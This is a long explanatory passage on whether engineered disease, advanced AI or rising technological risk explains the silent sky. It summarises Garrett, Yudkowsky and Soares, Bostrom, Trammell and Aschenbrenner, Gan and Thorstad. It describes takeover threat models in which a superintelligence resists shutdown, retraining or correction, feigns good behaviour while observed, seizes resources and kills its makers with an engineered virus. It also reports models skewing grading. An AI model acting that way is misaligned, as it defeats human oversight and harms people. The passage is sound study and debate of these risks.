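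Most of the deaths would come at the beginning. A population of ten billion would at first release a thousand pathogens a year, and would fall below a million within about 20 years. After that the decline would slow, because there would be fewer attackers. At 2 per cent growth a population doubles every 35 years, so one attack every 35 years would cancel the growth. If each person had a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing a pathogen each year, a population of about 300,000 would produce attacks at that rate.

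The population would therefore hover around 300,000 for thousands of years, until an unlucky run of attacks wiped it out. But so few people could hardly maintain the laboratories, computers and factories that biotechnology depends on. Technological society would have collapsed long before, and the attacks would probably have stopped with it, so the simulation supports collapse much better than it supports extinction.

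As with nuclear war, a collapse might not last. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) suggests that survivors could recover lost technology quickly, for example by setting up refuges that preserve knowledge and equipment.

Even slow recovery would greatly weaken the filter. Suppose survivors always rebuild within 10,000 years, and each new civilisation faces the same hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Only one in 22,000 would last long enough to complete Ivliev's 10,000 years of launches. But a planet would have time for about 90,000 attempts in a billion years, which gives about a 98 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

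### Biotechnology compared with superintelligence

Sotos uses his formula to argue that biotechnology deserves more attention than superintelligence. In his account, a superintelligence would be one more actor able to use dangerous tools that already exist. If 3,000 molecular biologists could each end civilisation, adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than any one of them would shorten the median lifetime of a civilisation by only 28 days.

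He also considers a much deadlier machine, with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, which he calculates is equivalent to 50,000 biologists. By his formula, adding this machine to the 3,000 biologists would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. The machine would make little difference only if biology had already put civilisation in extreme danger. With 180,000 capable biologists, for example, it would cut the median from 3.8 years to 3. His ranking of the two technologies therefore depends on a very high value of E, and a count of authors cannot show that E is that high.

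## The view that advanced AI ends technological civilisations

Sotos counted a superintelligence as one more actor among thousands who might misuse biology. Writers who think AI itself is a late filter instead expect a superintelligence to take control from its makers, who would have no way to regain it.

Bailey (2023) reached this view by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, an essay for American intelligence officers. He argued that natural disasters are too rare and that climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons require special expertise, and humanity has already lived with them for decades. That left technologies that spread widely and that nobody fully understands, and he thought AI was the most likely of these to end a civilisation. He did not consider engineered disease, which fits that description nearly as well.

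Bailey also compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species. Modern humans once shared the planet with Neanderthals, and only modern humans survived. The comparison is worrying for humanity, but it does little to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, because modern humans went on to spread across the planet and develop spaceflight. However, Bailey suggested that the filter might be an AI that has outlived its makers and now destroys any civilisation that reveals itself. This would require only one civilisation to have lost control of its AI, but that AI would have to remain undetected.

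### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, sets out a fuller version in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and, like us, develop AI early. In this scenario, AI then improves far faster than any living species can evolve, and rival groups build it into their weapons long before it is superintelligent. Automated systems make decisions so quickly that a clash could escalate well beyond what either side intended and end in a nuclear war that destroys the machines along with their makers.

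A civilisation that avoids such a war goes on to build a superintelligence. Ordinary AI may need living beings to keep it running, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. It would improve too quickly for anyone to supervise, and its makers would be using energy and space that it could use for computing. It could kill them, for instance by engineering and releasing a deadly virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines through brain implants, because the machines would gain little from bodies that need a lot of maintenance and wear out quickly.

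Settling other planets would offer some protection. If AI destroyed the population of one planet, people elsewhere could learn from the disaster, and remote outposts could even be used to test dangerous systems. But Garrett expects civilisations everywhere to develop superintelligence before they can establish self-sustaining settlements on other planets. AI advances with data and computing power, while the need for energy and materials and the harshness of space slow settlement. Humans might build superintelligence within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries.

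That order is a guess based on one example, and Garrett himself thinks AI will probably be a key tool for settling space. Distance would also protect settlers only if the AI stayed on Earth. A superintelligence that could kill everyone on Earth could presumably follow the survivors to Mars, and it would then be travelling through space itself.

Regulation might slow AI down, but Garrett doubts it will work, because some states will bend the rules and researchers all over the world are developing the technology. He concludes that all civilisations will probably misjudge how much AI will change them. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) calls this too pessimistic and objects that the word "probable" is "so soaked in our own outlook". A planet with a single government, for example, might have no rival states to start an AI arms race.

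### The number of civilisations

If AI nearly always wins the race, Garrett reasons, a civilisation can communicate for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1. For the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology, he also takes 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. It is ten times as generous as Sagan's figure. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any one time is then:

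N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

A lifetime of 100 years gives one civilisation, and 200 years gives two. Garrett points out that with so few, a telescope that covers only a small patch of sky at a time would have little chance of detecting a signal.

The result is consistent with our not having detected other civilisations, but so are other results. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below the optimistic 0.1. The table shows the result if the true value is one in a million.

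| Life, intelligence and technology factors combined | L | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 years | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 million years | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 200 years | 0.00002 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million years | 1 |

A radio astronomer would observe much the same thing in the scenarios in the first and last rows, although civilisations in the last row survive 50,000 times as long. Finding no signals is therefore evidence that N is small, but not that L is small. If the combined figure were one in ten billion, ours would probably be the only civilisation the galaxy had ever produced, and we would not need AI to explain the lack of signals.

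Under the optimistic figures, AI would also have to be a much more reliable filter. These figures imply one new civilisation per century, or about 100 million over the ten billion years of the galaxy's history. If even one in a million had survived AI and spread, there would have been about a hundred expanding civilisations. For it to be likely that none spread, each civilisation's chance of surviving AI and spreading must be well below one in 100 million.

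Garrett must also explain what happens to the machines after their makers die. He says a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He thinks probes carrying AI might leave for the nearest star before the end of this century. He takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further evidence of a filter. But a superintelligence that had killed its makers could become such a civilisation, and Ivliev objects that anyone with advanced AI and automated industry should at least send out quiet probes. Nuclear war is the only disaster Garrett describes that would destroy both the machines and their makers.

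### The case that superintelligence is lethal by default

Garrett spends only a few sentences on why a superintelligence would turn on its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case in detail in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement *Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

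Their argument begins with how developers make modern AI. Engineers set up a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure keeps changing the numbers until the system's outputs score well. Because nobody writes the system's goals line by line, it may end up pursuing something that merely went along with high scores during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food.

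Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can act only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and none of what it learns during life. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so it is more like upbringing than evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest, for example, will almost certainly condemn it too. The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but the difference they describe is real. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that today's leading systems learn from human writing, and that even their failures, such as flattering users, have had understandable causes.

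These are good reasons to doubt that an AI's goals would be random, but it is less clear that those goals would be safe. A system with good goals and one that only behaved well when observed could get the same test scores. MIRI compares this to watching someone play a board game, which will not show whether they would abuse real power. Barnett and colleagues answer that by this logic a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. But we can judge what coworkers want from a lifetime's experience, which nobody has with a superintelligence.

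An AI might also have no goals of its own. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. The reviewer later softened this objection after Anthropic reported that its models had skewed their grading to protect an author from punishment. MIRI answers more generally that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way and keeps playing to win.

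If a superintelligence does pursue goals, the argument continues, human control would be an obstacle to nearly all of them. It would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it kept running, kept the same goal and gained more resources. People could switch it off, retrain it or build a rival, so it would have a reason to stop them even if it had no survival instinct and bore them no ill will. MIRI adds that machines able to copy themselves might multiply so quickly that their waste heat made Earth uninhabitable within months.

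Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, say this argument works under certain assumptions. An important one is that the AI's goals are open-ended, since a system with a small task it could finish would have much less to gain from taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, and a single open-ended goal among them might be enough to motivate a takeover.

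Even an AI that took over might keep people alive. Economists know that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. After cars arrived, people had little use for most horses and turned many of them into glue. According to Collier, people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over, but disagree more about whether this would lead to human extinction.

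The last part of the argument builds on Bostrom's point that a civilisation can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. Engineers can use only weak systems to develop methods of keeping AI safe, but those methods must work the first time engineers apply them to a system strong enough to kill everyone and resist correction.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily but cannot take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, which would give people time to notice and fix problems. Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on a sudden leap in ability, though Yudkowsky denies this.

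Gradual progress would probably help, but only if people received honest warnings and acted on them. A system with harmful goals would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. MIRI also expects the world economy to depend more and more on AI, so switching AI off would be costly.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Earth, their argument does not establish a Great Filter. It concerns AI built with something like current techniques. MIRI thinks that safer methods are possible in principle, though finding them might take several generations, so a civilisation that waited could survive. Even if AI destroyed 90 per cent of the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, ten million would remain.

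### AI as a user of engineered disease

To show what a superintelligence might do, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. In a week they could do nearly 200 years of thinking. Experiments would still take time, which is one reason MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can carry out tests and attacks much faster than anything on a human scale. The virus in Garrett's paper is an example, so AI and engineered disease may be parts of the same disaster.

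AI would remove some of the main weaknesses of disease as a way to end a civilisation. A superintelligence could not catch the disease, and it would be much more skilled than the terrorists who have tried biological weapons. It could also keep attacking after the first pandemic, so survivors would have less chance to rebuild.

Disease does much less to fix the main weakness of AI as an explanation for the silent sky, because a virus would leave the machines intact. The exception is an AI that kills the workers before robots can run power stations and chip factories, since it would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to secure its own infrastructure first, but they think the threat of a rival AI could push it into acting prematurely. Both the machines and their makers might then be gone. This would explain the silence only if AI on nearly every inhabited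 planet became able to kill everyone and did so before it could keep itself running.

A person could also use AI to design a pathogen, and the AI would not have to be misaligned or superintelligent to help. In Sotos's model this would raise E, the number of actors who could end civilisation, so AI could shorten a civilisation's life without taking control of it.

### Which endings would silence a planet

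A war in which people use AI against each other could silence a planet by destroying the power stations and factories that people and machines both depend on. Putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons might make such a war more likely, but it would not make each bomb more destructive. Survivors might therefore still rebuild and end the silence, as they might after any other nuclear war.

If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, its makers' broadcasts would stop, but activity on the planet might not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to try to claim all the stars as resources. The more convincing their account is, the less it helps to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers would detect nothing only if the machines broke down or could achieve their goals on the planet without producing anything noticeable from afar.

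People could also lose control to AI gradually, without going extinct. Collier describes a widespread concern that AI could take over as economies and armed forces come to rely on it. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. If the loss were permanent and drastic, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

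Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is unlikely to end civilisation slowly, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. That reasoning applies to an AI that plans to take over, but people could give up control without any AI planning it.

A planet where this had happened would still have power stations and radio transmitters, and perhaps spacecraft. It would fall silent only if the AI systems in charge had no use for broadcasting or expansion and stopped everyone else from leaving. They would then have much the same effect as Hanson's world government, and their ban on leaving would have to hold for just as long.

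## The view that danger rises with technological power

The arguments about engineered disease and advanced AI both assume that a civilisation becomes more dangerous to itself as its technology becomes more powerful. One person or government can do more damage, the means of doing it become cheaper and take less skill, and new ones arrive faster than laws and treaties can adapt. If this holds for any technological species, it may not matter much which invention is fatal, since a civilisation that never built AI might still destroy itself with another technology.

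### Technological adolescence

Carl Sagan popularised the idea of a technological adolescence, in which a species can destroy itself but may not be mature enough to avoid doing so. In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived this stage. Sagan did not think the stage was usually fatal. In a passage from 1978 that Nielsen (2023) quotes, he called it "quite premature" to despair and conclude from the lack of detected alien signals that civilisations destroy themselves.

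In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that the danger was passing from states to individuals. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret knowledge, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not even need large facilities. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The astronomer Martin Rees, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100.

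Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes up Joy's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Mass destruction requires both ability and motive, which he thinks seldom go together. Someone who could make a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the skill by guiding them through each step.

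Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. Suppose the rate is one in a million and 30,000 people have the necessary skill. If they are as malicious as everyone else on average, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of them would want to commit mass destruction. If 100 million people could do it, about a hundred would want to. In Sotos's model, wider access raises E, the number of capable actors. If Amodei is right about skilled people, wider access also raises P, the average actor's yearly chance of attacking.

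Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people may choose to carry out a biological attack even when they can. A pathogen is hard to aim and might infect the attacker, and making one could take months of patient work. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

He also imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, with thinking machines as the last and hardest test. But he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. If most species had good odds, technological adolescence could not explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

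### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of this luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make a bomb. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from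 the world.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
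- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars combined, but people could recover from it. The hypothesis could therefore be true on every inhabited planet without explaining why we see no sign of other civilisations. Bostrom mentions a stricter version in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but he does not rely on it. He considers even the milder version an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

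He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How disaster comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter |
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
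| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction | Whichever side strikes first in a nuclear war survives |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | The climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is |

Engineered disease fits Bostrom's Type 1. He thinks most cities might escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

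In Type 2a, as few as two governments might have the dangerous weapon. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because its enemy could not find all its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear alone could have driven either side to fire first. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless, so misaligned AI could destroy a civilisation even if nobody wanted a disaster.

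In a Type 2b vulnerability, the ordinary actions of many people could together devastate civilisation, even if none of those people is powerful. Driving and farming could do this if greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

A near-precedent for Type 0 came in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated correctly that it would not. But scientists miscalculated the yield of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. They predicted six megatons and the bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A comparable mistake about the atmosphere could have ended life on Earth.

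### Surveillance and world government

Stopping all invention would prevent new "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. But he thinks this is unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can delay the danger but cannot remove it if protection remains much harder than destruction.

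Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives so that half as many wanted to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the technology, devastating civilisation might take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

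Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection requires much stronger policing and global government. States would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction to deal with Type 1 vulnerabilities. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

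Type 2a requires an authority that can make governments disarm, because surveillance would not stop them from attacking each other. A pathogen able to kill billions would require both surveillance and such an authority, because a single country that refused to police its own citizens would endanger everyone.

Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could lead to tyranny. Despots could use them to crush rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use them against minorities. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to show that another system worked better. Amodei also worries that fear of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Present-day dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but obedient machines would remove that limit.

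Bostrom replies that several independent bodies might have to approve any use of the system, and that it could reveal only the information an official needs. Governments could also build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, since it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in a panic. He argues that protection against black balls is a substantial reason for such powers, and one that has mostly been missing from debates about surveillance, but he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

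These replies are least convincing on permanence, because a government that can stop any small group from secretly making a weapon can probably also stop one from organising a revolt. It could also stop people from leaving the planet, and the world government Hanson imagines would need much the same powers to forbid colonists to go to other stars. The remedy for a vulnerable world could therefore keep a civilisation from becoming detectable to others, even if it killed nobody.

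### Constant, rising and falling risk

If technology keeps making civilisation more dangerous to itself, the hazard rate keeps rising. But it might also level off or fall, with very different results. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over every future year, the probability of surviving for ever is:

S = e^(−X)

The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate summed over time. X can be greater than 1 because it is not itself a probability. When X is 1, the probability of disaster is 63 per cent. The probability stays below 100 per cent only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough.

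Suppose a civilisation starts with a hazard rate of 1 in 500 a year. The table gives its chance of surviving under four assumptions about what happens next.

| Hazard rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 75% | Practically zero | Practically zero | Zero |
| Stays constant | 82% | 14% | 1 in 500 million | Zero |
| Falls slowly: to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 | 87% | 62% | 40% | Zero |
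| Halves every century | 87% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the hazard rate falls slowly, the remaining risks still add up without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. But this would not explain why we have detected no other civilisations, because 40 of every hundred would still have 10,000 years in which to spread. A late filter requires a hazard rate that stays high or rises, or a very dangerous period before the rate falls.

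### How wealth could reduce the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a reason the hazard rate might fall. New technology is often dangerous, but it also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in alternative energy research as evidence of a shift towards safety.

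In the growth model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A, and on the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, x:

hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent α determines how steeply danger rises with technology, and β determines how steeply it falls when people consume less to improve safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection.

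In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume as much as they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consuming the same amount and spend the whole gain on safety, the share they consume, x, falls to a half. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², so it halves. Spending the gain on safety lowers the hazard rate only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could avoid disaster only by cutting consumption towards zero, which would also destroy civilisation.

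How much people spend on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much to them as the last, the hazard rate falls too slowly and disaster is eventually certain. If each doubling is worth less, they shift towards safety fast enough that disaster can be avoided. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard economic estimate that each doubling is worth about 71 per cent of the previous one.

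The hazard rate then rises while people are relatively poor and falls once they are rich enough to make large sacrifices. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, the rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year, peaks around 2050 and eventually declines by 0.4 per cent a year, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the settings to produce a clear picture, so the 65 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

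### Why faster growth might be safer

In this model, faster growth reduces the total risk because a civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the risk of disaster is 9.5 per cent if a stage lasts a century and 4.9 per cent if it lasts 50 years. Faster growth also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. But the effect can be small. In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years' growth raises humanity's chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

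If growth stopped, the hazard rate would stay constant, which would eventually be fatal. This is the main message of Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation*, a popular version of the argument.

The result changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. In Bostrom's urn, for example, the risk comes from drawing the ball. If each draw carries a fixed risk, drawing faster only makes a disaster happen sooner, while stopping prevents it. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth can increase the total risk. But humanity already lives with some risky technologies, so stopping development is not safe either. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high.

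They compare faster and slower progress in all technologies. Speeding up only the dangerous ones could be disastrous. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero.

The model also assumes a single planner who chooses sensibly for the whole world. In an online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that states may pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. This is Bostrom's Type 2a vulnerability, and a model without rival states cannot show that wealth would remove it.

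Actual spending on safety also looks low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar per million of its output. They think the figure greatly understates the effort because it excludes the cost of regulation and measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

### The time of perils

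Some writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", when its risk of destroying itself is unusually high, and that this risk will later fall to a very low level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this view to Sagan. The view matters to people who want to reduce existential risk, because a civilisation that survives this period could have a very long future.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that a high estimate of the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century carried a one-in-five chance of extinction, humanity would last another four full centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would raise the average to five. If the risk were only one in a thousand per century, removing this century's risk would also add one century, raising the average from 999 to 1,000.

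People who think the risk is high can claim that safety work today protects a vast future only if they also expect the risk to drop sharply later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted this drop without a strong defence. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it is not obvious that more technology will make it safer.

Thorstad thinks the growth model is the best argument for such a drop, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his later work. But he objects that the early version linked risk to consumption, when technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers this objection, because in it technology raises the hazard rate directly.

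That answers the objection as he stated it, but the new model still assumes that safety spending can reduce risk faster than economic growth raises it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his first version that it might not. If risk rises steeply as the economy grows and the returns to safety research fall quickly, disaster may be unavoidable.

If 65 per cent of civilisations survive a time of perils, as in the simulation, it would remove only about a third of them, far too few to explain why we have detected no others.

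### Attack and defence

Whether β is larger than α depends largely on whether progress helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage for now, partly because a pathogen can spread faster than people can organise a response, a reason Sotos also gives.

Some defences avoid this delay. Amodei mentions ultraviolet light that disinfects the air, which could be installed before an attack and would not have to be designed for a particular pathogen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that monitoring wastewater can help detect an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Shared defences like these would remain useful as the number of possible attackers grew. Amodei thinks future technology could conceivably give defenders the advantage. If it does, survival may depend on whether those defences are available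 before the worst weapons.

AI could also help both attackers and defenders in computer security, but Amodei is more hopeful there. He thinks that with enough investment, defenders might keep up with attackers or even overtake them. One reason is that defenders can use AI to search their own software for flaws, and a repair can reach millions of machines within hours, faster than any vaccine can reach people. He also considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people on a large scale.

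The danger from misaligned AI depends on how the system's abilities compare with people's knowledge of how to control it. The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In his main scenario, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If development proceeds at full speed in this scenario, there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control.

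Slowing AI development reduces the danger only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise, each step to a more powerful system is just as dangerous, and people spend longer living with each risky system along the way. In one of Gan's plans, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development and finishes no more than a year late, which lowers the risk to 8 per cent.

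Better use of computing power can also reduce the risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that moving some computing power from serving customers to safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without slowing AI progress. These figures come from forecasters' judgements and an assumed rate of progress in safety research. Nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

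## The view that neither route is likely to kill everyone

Most published probabilities of human extinction are based on forecasters' judgements, and many researchers think those probabilities are far too high. These researchers generally accept that AI or an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people, but they doubt that either would kill everyone, because people live in so many places and a few thousand survivors might be enough to continue the species. They also complain that people who give high estimates rarely explain how they arrived at them.

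### Thorstad on engineered pandemics

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind this figure and found mostly facts that sceptics already accept.

Ord describes how a Dutch scientist passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals, and he lists pathogens that have escaped from laboratories. Thorstad replies that experts have studied the dangers of such research for years without reaching anything like Ord's conclusion. In 2014 the US government commissioned a report on the subject, which ran to about a thousand pages. The report does not mention existential risk, and the worst outbreak it modelled killed 80 million people, or about 1 per cent of humanity.

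Ord also discusses the Soviet biological weapons programme, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. One expert concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle, though he cautioned that outsiders still don't know everything about the programme. This is good evidence that biological weapons are of little use to an army, but weaker evidence that a pathogen meant to kill everyone would fail.

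Ord suggests that a state might build such a pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons already serve this purpose and are much easier to aim.

Like Sotos, Ord worries about who might misuse biotechnology as it spreads. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite. Thorstad says research shows that the cult did not seek to destroy humanity. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect a real biological attack to use a mediocre strain and crude methods.

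A reader of Thorstad's essay objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole century. What amateurs could do with biology in 2023 may be a poor guide to what they could do in 2085, and nobody can have direct evidence about 2085 yet. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the danger, but it is not a reason to put the risk at 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000.

### Where to start with very small probabilities

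Thorstad also thinks that writers on existential risk readily accept enormous numbers, such as 10^50 future people, but forget how small a probability can be. He argues that most events have a 1 in 10 billion chance or less of ending humanity, so anyone who proposes a much higher figure needs a solid argument for it.

Thorstad applies this to Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics. He doubts that even one existential catastrophe would result if covid-19 happened 10,000 times. Another reader replied that we should imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than covid-19.

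The history of other species suggests a starting point between these extremes. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of extinction from all natural causes of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. That is much higher than 1 in 10 billion, but Ord's figure for natural pandemics alone is just as high. He says most of that pandemic risk comes from the possibility of a permanent collapse, but Thorstad finds no real argument for that either.

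The lack of a good argument for a high estimate does not make a very low one correct. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimates of the risks from research, warfare and terrorism add up to about 1 in 3,700 per century. That is about 120 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, but more than a million times higher than 1 in 10 billion. Thorstad thinks even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates lack credible support.

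### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by finding one. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

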